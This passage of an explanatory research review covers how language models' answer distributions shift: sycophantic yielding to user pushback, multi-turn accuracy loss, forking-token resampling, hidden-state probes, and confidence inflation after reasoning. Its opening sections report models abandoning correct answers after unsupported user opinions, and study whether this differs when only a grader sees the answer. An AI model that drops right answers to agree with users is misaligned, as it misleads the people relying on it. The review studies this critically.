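The two Llama models switched away from right answers after an unsupported opinion more often than they corrected wrong answers after a reference note. The rates come from different questions, though, and when only a few answers are possible, a model that switched after any second message would score high in all three columns. Qwen3 8B is the clearest example of a model that responds to evidence much more than to pressure.

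Training against sycophancy can damage this ability. On a fact-checking set, training Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers reduced how often it yielded by 32.9 percentage points, but with the plain note it also reduced corrections by 53.7 points. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and slightly increased corrections, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

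### The same claim from different sources

These models are small, and most are a year or more old. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four current models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI. Each model received multiple-choice questions that it had already answered correctly, now with one added sentence in favour of a wrong option. A user's unsupported belief changed more answers than the opinion of an unnamed other person, but far fewer than a claim from a credible source such as a textbook or a lookup tool. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with whichever looked more trustworthy.

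This pattern resembles weighing evidence more than trying to please the user. Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's belief influenced the answers about as much as before. They used a separate points game to check that the models could use information about who would see the reply. The result makes it less likely that models adjust their answers because the user will see them. Training on human approval could still have created the habit of leaning toward the user's belief, since a habit can persist without reward.

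Models that adopted users' positions less often also tended to adopt reliable sources' positions less often. On a mixed set of questions, where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5 the rates were 78% and 98%. These rates alone can't establish that Sonnet 5 adopts suggestions too readily or that Opus 5 rejects them too readily, because the right response depends on how sure the model was beforehand, as in the two-turn experiment.

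Comparisons within a single model avoid this difficulty. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned against sycophancy, the influence of users and of reliable sources fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 in the four current models. In two small open models, they also set to zero 1,000 weights that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. The models' scores on general tasks hardly changed.

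Other experiments try to isolate how much of a shift in probability occurs because a belief is the user's rather than someone else's. *BASIL* (2025) presents a claim in the abstract, then as a third person's belief, and then as the user's. It measures each step in log-odds, so that the steps can be added. If the claim's probability goes from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.80, the log-odds rise by 0.44 when a third person holds the belief and by another 0.54 when the user does. *BASIL* also measures how far the model's probabilities depart from Bayes' rule with and without the user's belief, because a shift towards the user's belief can bring the model closer to the rational value.

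Attributing a position to the model itself also has an effect, as the experiments with hidden answers suggested. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model held most strongly to a moral position when the prompt described it as the model's own past judgement, less strongly when it was the user's, and least when it was another AI's. The effect depended largely on the word "your". It was large in older models and much weaker in five newer ones, so results from 2024 or 2025 may no longer indicate its size accurately. Small differences in wording complicate all such comparisons. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) needed separate controls for wording and position because its prompts put a verified source's answer in a note before the question and the user's answer after it, in the words of a self-described expert.

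### How a suggestion shifts the distribution

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe these shifts with a formula. For a message $m$ that proposes an answer, the new probability of each answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x, m) \propto p(a \mid x)^{w}\, \exp \phi(a)$$

where $\phi$ is zero for every answer except the proposed one. An ideal reasoner would have $w = 1$, which leaves its earlier odds intact, and would put all the new information into $\phi$. In nine models that solved arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

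A weight below 1 flattens the earlier distribution, just as a higher temperature would. With $w = 0.4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 2.5, an answer at 0.90 with a single rival at 0.10 falls to 0.71 before the suggestion adds anything to the rival. If the suggestion then multiplies the rival's odds by 3, the original answer ends at 0.45, below the rival. With $w = 1$ it would have ended at 0.75. On this account, a suggestion both raises the probability of the proposed answer and reduces the influence of the model's earlier distribution. The weight was higher when a user proposed the value than when a tool did, so the earlier distribution had more influence after a user's suggestion, in line with the results for newer models.

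The formula also implies that a mistake is more persuasive if the model was already inclined to make it. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator working out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. A wrong result of 137 is more likely to mislead than 138, because 137 has the right last digit and passes a quick check. However, in a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. A low probability of "true" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the answer.

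### Tasks that unfold over several turns

Users often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received everything at once (a figure caption in the paper gives 35%). Most of the drop came from lower reliability, meaning that results varied more from run to run. Only a little came from a decline in the models' best performance. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, attempt a full solution too early and then rely on that attempt. They date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may differ for newer models.

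Here each new message legitimately changes the task, and the model loses accuracy because its answers to earlier versions remain in the context. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable loss in guessing games, where a model names a city or an object from clues that arrive turn by turn. Accuracy was similar when the clues came in a single summary. The paper's example prompts contain the clues but none of the model's earlier guesses, which may explain the difference.

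Confidence should rise in these games as the clues narrow down the possibilities, but often it didn't. With Llama 3.1 8B in the city game, the share of turn pairs in which confidence rose, minus the share in which it fell, was 9 percentage points for agreement between samples, −7 for stated confidence, and 69 for a question about whether the clues were sufficient to establish the answer. To check that such a rise reflects information and not just a longer conversation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint was valid and being told yes. The sufficiency question distinguished real clues from empty exchanges better than the other measures did.

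Their calibration measure takes the gap between average confidence and average accuracy at each stage of the game. Unlike ECE@T, it doesn't sort answers by confidence, so overconfident and underconfident answers at the same stage can cancel out. The measured gap was still 35% for the sufficiency question in the city game, where the model guessed right only 15% of the time.

### When it is reasonable to yield

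Someone might reply that a model which gives way to users is only being sensible, because people tend to object when something is wrong. The reply is sound if the premise is true. By Bayes' rule, an objection should divide the odds that the answer is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{answer right})}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose the complaints in their experiment at random, so the ratio is 1 and a model that yields to them makes an error. Yielding might be useful with real users if the ratio for their complaints is well above 1.

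*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides some of the data needed to estimate how much a user's pushback should lower a model's confidence in its answer. The study uses logs of real conversations in which ChatGPT challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. After a challenge, 19.3% of the users who replied pushed back when a language model judged the assistant to be right, and 23.8% when it judged the assistant to be wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1.23, which would lower a confidence of 0.80 only to 0.76. With a second model as judge, on a smaller sample, the rates were 13.8% and 26.6%, a ratio of 1.93, which would lower 0.80 to 0.67. In both cases, the model should keep an answer it held at 0.80.

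These estimates are rough. The two judges agreed only moderately about which positions were correct, and the comparison was not planned in advance. Users who had been told their view was mistaken also had a reason to object whether or not the assistant was right. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, however. After being challenged, a GPT-based simulator pushed back 21.1% of the time when the assistant was right and 48.8% when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.3. A model trained or tested with such a simulator could learn to give objections more weight than those of real users deserve.

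The ratio surely varies with the setting. People who work with coding agents often object with specific information, and *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts their pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that the code doesn't work. A failed program is good evidence of a mistake. In *ChatBench* (2025), users overrode wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B much more often than from GPT-4o, partly because the weaker model gave more of them. Within a set of questions, users were more often right when they were more confident, so a firm objection may deserve more weight than a hesitant one.

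To decide how much a particular assistant should yield to objections, its developers would need a sample of real conversations with independently checked answers, including conversations in which the user didn't object. For each answer, they would record the model's confidence before the user replied and whether the reply gave a reason, expressed doubt without a reason, or asked a new question. They could then compare how often users objected to right and wrong answers that had started with similar confidence. The starting confidence has to be similar because users may object more on hard questions, where the model's probabilities are already lower. Otherwise, lowering the model's confidence after an objection would count the same difficulty twice.

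## Resampling experiments that follow the answer as the text is written

A user's message can move the answer distribution in any direction, but while the model is writing its reply, the only new text is its own. To find out which of its tokens affect the answer, researchers can go back to a point in the reply, have the model write the rest again many times, and count how often each answer appears. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token with GPT-3.5 to look for forking tokens, where a likely alternative would have led to a very different outcome. Later studies have built on their method.

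### How the method works

The model first writes one reply by greedy decoding. At each position in that reply, software lists up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. The software then adds each listed token in turn to the reply's text before that position and has the model write 30 continuations for each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation.

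Suppose two tokens qualify at some position, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Answer A follows in 27 of 30 continuations after the first token and in 3 of 30 after the second, so its probability is about 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Before either token is chosen, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. In the chain rule, 0.9 and 0.1 are estimates of $p_{k+1}(a \mid v)$, and 0.58 is an estimate of $p_k(a)$. The position is a fork because 0.9 and 0.1 are far apart.

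The formula in the paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent, so the formula, taken literally, counts their probability twice. If 20 of 30 continuations ended in A and 10 in B, but each B continuation was ten times as probable as each A continuation, A's share would be 0.17 instead of 0.67. Shorter continuations are usually more probable, so the error would favour answers that the model reaches in few tokens. Anyone who repeats the method should probably give the continuations equal weight.

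The method is expensive. A reply of 150 tokens with two candidates at each position needs 9,000 continuations. Bigelow and colleagues generated about a million tokens per reply, at a cost of about $2, and therefore used only 30 questions for most of their seven tasks. (For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they seem to have used about 18 from each of three difficulty levels.)

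### A wrong name at token 34

One HotpotQA question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and the right answer was Robin Tunney. Until token 34, the answer distribution was spread out, with Tunney the most likely answer. The reply then named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the distribution collapsed to her name. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the continuations led to completely different answers. The reply later stated, also falsely, that Mia Sara had appeared in a particular film, but this error had little effect because the answer was already settled.

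Bigelow and colleagues compared this result with three ordinary measures of confidence. In 300 fresh replies, Tunney was the most common answer. At the end of the fixed reply, the answer-token probability for Mia Sara and the model's stated confidence were both close to 100%. Bigelow and colleagues summarise the case as about 40% confidence at the first token and about 100% at the last. But the leading answer changed in between, so the two figures are for different answers.

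The text before token 34 is the same in both branches, so that token causes the difference between them, apart from sampling noise. The comparison doesn't explain why the model gave "Mia" such a high probability, and only the answer key shows that the collapse was a mistake. If the reply had named Tunney, the distribution might have collapsed just as sharply to the right answer. A false claim that the model makes in nearly every reply would cause no fork, because the wrong answer would be the most probable one from the start.

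In a physics question from MMLU, the distribution stayed uncertain until the reply stated its result. An equation in the previous sentence came to 8.9 m/s², which was the right answer, but the reply continued with "a = 9.8 m/s²". At the first digit of that result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Here the probability of the first answer token revealed the uncertainty, but a probability measured after the reply already contained 9.8 would not have shown it.

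Some forks are harder to interpret. In a GSM8K problem with the answer 21, the answer distribution changed abruptly at two opening parentheses. If a parenthesis followed the words "weekly consumption", the most common answer was $3,528, and if "by" followed, it was $504. Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the parenthesis may have led to a different conversion between days and weeks, but the answer counts alone can't confirm this. The right answer was the most common at the start of the reply but disappeared from the distribution partway through.

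### How common abrupt changes are

To count such changes across all seven tasks, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the distribution at each position was from the distribution at the start. They then fitted a series of straight lines to these distances and counted a reply as having an abrupt change if the odds of at least one break were above 9 to 1.

| Task | What the model had to do | Replies with an abrupt change | Average survival |
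|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

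With so few questions, these shares are imprecise. A result of 0 out of 30 could come from a true rate of nearly 10%, and 19 out of 30 (63%) could come from a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 80%. Many of the changes in LastLetter came at the tokens that stated the final answer, as in the physics question. In CoinFlip, an easy task for GPT-3.5, most distributions barely changed from the first token to the last.

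The counts also depend on how the detection works. When a distribution hardly moved, the software tended to report false breaks, so the researchers adjusted a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the data. Measuring only the distance from the starting distribution can also hide a change. If three answers are equally likely at first, certainty about A and certainty about B are equally far from the start, so a switch between them would leave the distance unchanged.

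Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the estimated probability of a break there, and many of the clearest breaks were at probable tokens. But the averaging property limits the size of those breaks. If the next token has probability $q$, the answer distribution before it is a mixture in which that token's branch has weight $q$, so writing the token can't change any answer's probability by more than $1 - q$. A token with a probability of 0.95 can move an answer by at most 5 percentage points, so any larger change estimated there must be in the wrong place or partly noise. Large jumps can occur only at tokens where the model could easily have written something else, and most tokens of that kind affect only the wording.

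The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, the researchers added up the probabilities of all alternatives that would have led to a very different answer distribution. (With two possible answers, this means a difference of more than 42 percentage points.) Survival is the chance of getting through the whole reply without drawing such an alternative, so small risks at each token add up over a long reply. The formula given in both the preprint and the published version (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2025) would make survival rise along the reply. The plotted curves fall, so they presumably come from the standard calculation, which multiplies together the chances of avoiding such an alternative at each token.

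A survival of 0.20 doesn't mean that 80% of fresh replies would end differently, because the calculation assumes that the model follows the fixed reply word for word until it reaches a fork. A fresh reply will often leave the fixed one earlier, at a token that doesn't affect the answer, and never reach that fork. This may be why survival was low in CoinFlip even though the answer was almost certain throughout. Across all the tasks, survival had almost no correlation with the number of abrupt changes.

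### Sampling noise and a cheaper estimate

With 30 continuations and a true probability of 0.5, an estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. If the true probability stayed at 0.5 for 200 tokens, with a single candidate token at each position, neighbouring estimates would still differ by more than 25 percentage points about 5% of the time, or about ten false jumps in one reply. A jump between two neighbouring positions is therefore weak evidence of a fork, much weaker than a shift that persists over many tokens.

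Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise in Llama 3 8B and in a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama. They used 100 MMLU questions and collected 200 continuations for each candidate, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the reasoning model. For two questions they collected 1,000. Independent batches of continuations differed by almost exactly as much as random draws should, and the differences shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, so four times as many continuations halve the error. With hundreds of continuations, the curves became smooth but kept sharp steps at a few positions. Some of the apparent chaos in curves based on fewer samples is therefore noise.

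Neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same distribution, so one can pool their answers. The estimator in *Forking Fast* looks for breaks in the distribution, then averages over nearby positions between them. With Llama, 30 continuations at every fourth token were as informative after pooling as about 100 without it. Five continuations with pooling were as informative as 25 without, but pooling gave no improvement when there were already 100. Overall, *Forking Fast* estimates that the method reduces the sampling needed by about 15-fold between forks, or about 4-fold if the estimates at the forks themselves must stay accurate.

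The estimator is least useful at the largest forks, where it was slightly less accurate than the unpooled answers. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, so the paper recommends using the estimates without the intervals. An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, and both models studied are small, so an independent replication on larger models would be valuable.

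Resampling at fewer positions also saves money, but it makes forks harder to locate. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks was about 7 percentage points of misplaced probability when Llama was resampled at every fourth token, 9 points at every eighth and 16 points at every sixteenth. The error stayed near 16 points at spacings of 32 to 64 tokens. According to the paper, this suggests that the method has effectively missed the fork. Widely spaced samples can show that the distribution changed somewhere between two positions, but not which token changed it.

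### The choice of the fixed reply

A greedy reply can end in an answer that most replies wouldn't give. Suppose the first token has three options with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first option always leads to answer B, and the other two to answer A. Greedy decoding takes the first option and gives answer B, although answer A has a probability of 0.60. In the HotpotQA and GSM8K cases, the greedy reply also ended in a different answer from the one that was most likely at the start.

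The averaging property doesn't hold along a greedy reply, because the model didn't draw the tokens at random. The distribution can drift in the same direction across many greedy replies, so the shares of abrupt changes in GPT-3.5's greedy replies may not apply to the sampled replies that users normally receive.

Following a sampled reply avoids this bias, but the result then depends on which reply is sampled, because another reply to the same question may fork at a different step or not at all. To learn where a model tends to fork on a question, researchers would need to follow several sampled replies, which multiplies the computation. They could then see whether the forks occur at the same step of the argument or only at particular wordings.

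### Different routes to right and wrong answers

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues followed one sampled trace per question and estimated the answer distribution at every 16th token. A trace of 240 tokens then needs only 256 continuations. This allowed them to study sixteen open models on GSM8K, ARC (science questions), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and the algebra problems in MATH. They sorted the traces by when the right answer was the most probable one, counting ties:

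| Category | Right answer leads at the start | In between | At the end | Answer the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Yes | Always | Yes | Right |
| Rescue | No | Either | Yes | Right |
| Detour success | Yes | Loses the lead for a time | Yes | Right |
| Fragile success | Either | Either | No | Right |
| Never discovered | No | Never | No | Wrong |
| Escape | Yes | Either | No | Wrong |
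| Failed rescue | No | Leads for a time | No | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | Either | Either | Yes | Wrong |

The reply about the actress would be an escape, so the model would have done better to answer at the start. More reasoning might have helped if the right answer had never been the most likely one. Models with similar accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these categories, so they may need different remedies.

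But sampling noise can put a trace in the wrong category. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.55 throughout a trace and its only rival has 0.45. With 16 continuations per position, the right answer will appear to trail its rival at about 26% of positions. Over 16 positions, the chance that it never appears to trail is below 1%, so a trace whose distribution never changed would almost always look as if the lead had switched. This error is much less likely when one answer is nearly certain, so some of the difference between models may reflect only how concentrated their answers are.

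The same caution applies to the study's measure of commitment, the point after which one answer keeps a share of at least 80% until the end. This point varied more between traces from the same model on the same benchmark (a standard deviation of 32% of the trace's length) than between the models' averages (16%). Some of that variation comes from noise in the 16 samples. In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned versions committed earlier on average and were more accurate. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 delayed commitment but had no consistent effect on accuracy. Earlier commitment may not cause higher accuracy, since easier questions would tend to produce both.

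Many earlier methods track only the entropy of the answer, which is easier to summarise because it is a single number at each point. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that this number can't identify the path of the answer probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.9 throughout one trace and B has 0.9 throughout another, the entropy is 0.47 bits at every point in both, even though the likely answers are opposite. Knowing the final answer as well wouldn't be enough, because a trace that moved from 0.9 for B to 0.9 for A could have the same entropy at both measured points as one that stayed at 0.9 for A.

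The proof only requires swapping two labels, so how much it matters in practice depends on whether real traces differ in this way. When the researchers compared traces from different models on the same question, even those with closely matching entropy curves sometimes had different leading answers and belonged to different categories. Unlike entropy, the full distribution shows which answers are competing and whether the lead has changed, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

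### Predicting the distribution from hidden states

Resampling would be unnecessary if researchers could read the answer distribution from the model's internal vectors, called hidden states. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, using Llama 3.2 3B and ten multiple-choice mathematics problems from AQuA. They estimated the distribution at each token by resampling, then trained a linear probe, a single learned multiplication, to predict it from the hidden state at that token.

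At the eighth layer, the probe had an average loss of 0.11, where 0 would be a perfect prediction. Always putting all the probability on the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85, and spreading it evenly across the answers gave 1.53. If the true distribution put all the probability on one answer, a loss of 0.11 would mean that the probe gave that answer a probability of about 0.90.

The text itself may reveal where a reply is heading, so Zur and colleagues also trained a probe on the hidden states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed Llama's text. This probe had a loss of 0.19. Another model could therefore get most of the predictive information from the text, but Llama's own hidden states predicted its answers somewhat better. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama represents the alternative paths it could take, though part of the gap might instead come from differences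 in size and quality between the two models.

A second experiment intervened on the hidden states. In one problem, a book sells at a 10% profit for 27.50, and the task is to find the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The cost is 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Llama calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" (token 114), and its answer distribution shifted sharply towards a 3% loss.

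The researchers computed the difference between the average hidden states in 500 replies that ended in the right answer and 500 that didn't. They then added this difference to the hidden states from a chosen token onward. This often steered the reply to the right answer when they started before token 114, but almost never when they started at that token or later. Across token positions in this problem, the intervention's success correlated at 0.57 with the right answer's original probability, both on a logarithmic scale.

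This goes further than swapping tokens, because it changes the model's internal state while leaving the earlier text unchanged. But it doesn't show what originally made "loss" likely. The difference that worked best came from near the end of the replies, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may partly represent the words of the answer instead of the reasoning that leads to it. The steering experiment also covered only four problems, which the researchers chose because the model was uncertain about them.

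The evidence for prediction has a similar limit. The researchers tested the probe on tokens left out of its training, but these seem to come from the same replies as the training tokens. Since the distribution often stays almost constant for long stretches, the probe could do well by identifying which stretch a token belongs to. It also estimates the current distribution, so it can detect a fork after the model has written the forking token, but not necessarily before. To replace resampling, the probe would have to work on questions it had never been trained on. To predict forks, it would also have to estimate how the distribution would change after each likely next token.

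## Comparisons of confidence measures with and without reasoning

Resampling shows that an answer can be settled well before the reply states it, and a probability read from the final tokens is measured after that point. That probability could still be useful if it were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests this in models that take both images and text, comparing replies with and without a reasoning trace.

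### The prediction rejection ratio

Welch and colleagues score a confidence measure by how well it picks out the answers to withhold. Suppose software discards a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the error rate among those that remain. If it discards answers at random, the error rate stays about the same. With a good measure, the wrong answers go first and the error rate falls quickly. The prediction rejection ratio compares the measure with random and ideal discarding:

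$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the measure's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the ideal curve}}$$

The ideal curve comes from discarding every wrong answer before any right one. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and negative for a ranking worse than chance.

If one of five answers is wrong, random discarding keeps the expected error rate at 20%, while ideal discarding removes the wrong answer first and brings the rate to zero. If the measure discards the wrong answer second, the error rate rises to 25% before falling to zero, and the ratio is about 0.69. If it discards the wrong answer third, the ratio is about 0.27.

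Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them wouldn't change the ratio. It also depends little on the model's accuracy, which is useful here because reasoning changes accuracy too.

### Results on four datasets

The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also included a version trained to reason without such a prompt. The datasets were MathVista (mathematics problems with images), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions), OK-VQA (questions about pictures that require outside knowledge) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs of pets to classify). The pet dataset served as a control because reasoning should help little there.

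Each cell below gives the result for direct answers, prompted reasoning and the reasoning-trained model, in that order. The last three columns are prediction rejection ratios. "Self-check" is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when judging its own answer. Agreement is calculated from ten sampled replies.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Answer-token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
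| MathVista | 63.6% / 70.4% / 80.3% | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% / 46.0% / 56.6% | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% / 52.1% / 56.0% | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% / 76.2% / 77.2% | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |

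On MathVista, prompting the model to reason made it more accurate but halved the ratio for the answer-token probability. The ratio for agreement nearly doubled. In the reasoning-trained model, ranking answers by their answer-token probability was barely better than chance, although four in five answers were correct.

Welch and colleagues also tested prompted reasoning in Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Across these models and Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer-token ratio fell on all four datasets. They describe agreement as robust. Its ratio rose for all four models on three of the datasets, but fell for all four on the pet photographs, by about half in Qwen3-VL-8B.

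Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate on OK-VQA and the pet photographs when it answered directly than when it was prompted to reason first. The plain answer-token probability from direct answering, which took the least computation, also ranked the model's answers better than any measure did after reasoning.

Part of the drop on MMMU-Pro-Vision may be an artefact of rounding. Each answer there is a single token, and after prompted reasoning the ratio was 0.376 for the entropy of that token's distribution and 0.123 for its probability. When nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, rounding may give many answers the same score, while their entropies could still differ.

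### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace converges on an answer, that answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it, whether or not it is right. In one of their examples, the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but the correct length is 2 inches. Its probability for the wrong answer rises sharply as the trace approaches its conclusion and ends higher than it was without a trace.

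The chain rule implies that the probability of whichever answer the trace reaches will tend to rise as the trace proceeds. The researchers' new claim is that this rise has little to do with whether the answer is correct. They cut traces on MathVista at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

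Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the order unchanged, so an equal average rise can't explain the worse ranking by itself. The rise must also vary between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, and how often the trace mentions the answer could be one of them. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers, while agreement and the self-check were almost unrelated to how often the answer appeared.

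Longer traces went with lower confidence after the researchers controlled for correctness, so length alone is unlikely to be what inflates confidence. This result doesn't rule length out, because harder questions tend to produce both longer traces and more doubt, and comparing different questions can't show how lengthening the same trace would change confidence.

Reasoning might also correct the errors that were easiest to detect. The remaining errors would then be ones the model was confident about all along, and the ratio would fall even if reasoning hadn't inflated any probability. This could explain some of the drop on MathVista, but not the drops on OK-VQA and the pet photographs, where prompted reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy.

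### Masking the answer in the trace

To test their account more directly, Welch and colleagues replaced every exact occurrence of the model's answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's traces with a mask symbol, then recalculated that answer's probability given the edited trace. The answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy or in the kind of error can't explain the result. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the answer-token probability, using only questions where the answer appeared in the trace (3,900 on OK-VQA).

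| Dataset | Direct answer | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the loss, while masking random tokens recovered about 19%, so general damage to the text explains only a small part of the improvement. This result may not be typical of all replies, because the full-trace ratio was lower on these questions (0.141) than on the whole dataset (0.241).

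Welch and colleagues take the remaining gap between 0.475 and 0.498 as a sign that a trace can point to its answer without naming it. The gap is too small to show this, especially since the direct answers were a different set and slightly more accurate. If anything, the OK-VQA result supports the narrower explanation that the model mostly repeats words it has already written. These traces average only about 49 tokens, so an answer named in one makes up a large part of it.

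The MathVista result is harder to interpret. Masking the answer recovered only about 21% of the loss, and masking random tokens made the ranking worse than chance, probably because it removed numbers and steps that the solution needed. Masking the answer may do similar damage, since an answer of 4 could also appear as a quantity in the working. Removing the answer itself improves the ratio by only the observed 0.085 if masking it does no such damage, and by 0.232, the difference between the two masked ratios, if it does as much damage as random masking. Masking also can't remove indirect hints, such as a trace that ends in "12 + 5 =", which makes 17 predictable without containing it.

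### Repeated answers in one conversation

In a further experiment on 200 MathVista problems, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer, then asked it several times to reason further and answer again, with all the earlier traces and answers still in the context. The log-probability of the answer tokens was clearly below zero in the first round, but from the second round on it was close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. Welch and colleagues report that accuracy did not improve as this probability rose.

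The result resembles those of the two-turn experiments, in which a visible earlier answer raised confidence without adding evidence. In this experiment the earlier reasoning was visible too, so we can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the reasoning.

### The same comparison with text alone

Welch and colleagues suggest that the problem is especially serious with images, because a trace can contain a firm conclusion about a picture that remains ambiguous. But studies of text-only questions had already found a similar problem. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, once telling them to reply with only a letter and once telling them to reason first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones.

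The expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five of the seven models, for instance from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-4o it fell from 0.13 to 0.11, probably because accuracy improved as well. The clearest comparison uses only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times, so its accuracy couldn't change. On these questions the ECE rose in all seven models, though in GPT-4o only from 0.07 to 0.09.

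One of their examples doesn't fit the idea that confidence rises because the trace converges on an answer. A model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, and its trace wrongly accepted all four as symptoms. The model still chose the right option, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. This is only one case, but it suggests that reasoning can also raise the probability in other ways.

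*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% and lowered the AUROC of its answer-token probability from 0.860 to 0.774. Only about 27 wrong answers remained after reasoning, so the 0.774 is imprecise. On MMLU, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek still made more than 3,000 errors after reasoning, so the drop in its AUROC from 0.718 to 0.642 is unlikely to be due to chance.

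Their broader test of eight measures on open questions and summaries gave a weaker result. With reasoning, ranking got worse in 440 of 768 set-ups (57%), compared with the roughly half expected if reasoning made no difference. Perplexity, which depends on average token probability, got worse in 64 of 96 (67%). Two measures that compare several samples got worse less often, but still in 104 of 192 (54%).

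Uncertainty that disappears from the answer tokens may still be visible earlier in the reply. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared averages over the answer tokens with averages over the whole reply on three sets of mathematics problems. The whole-reply averages had a lower ECE for every model and dataset, although some confidence intervals overlapped. However, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept fairly well-calibrated answer probabilities in the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

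### Confidence that reasoning models state in words

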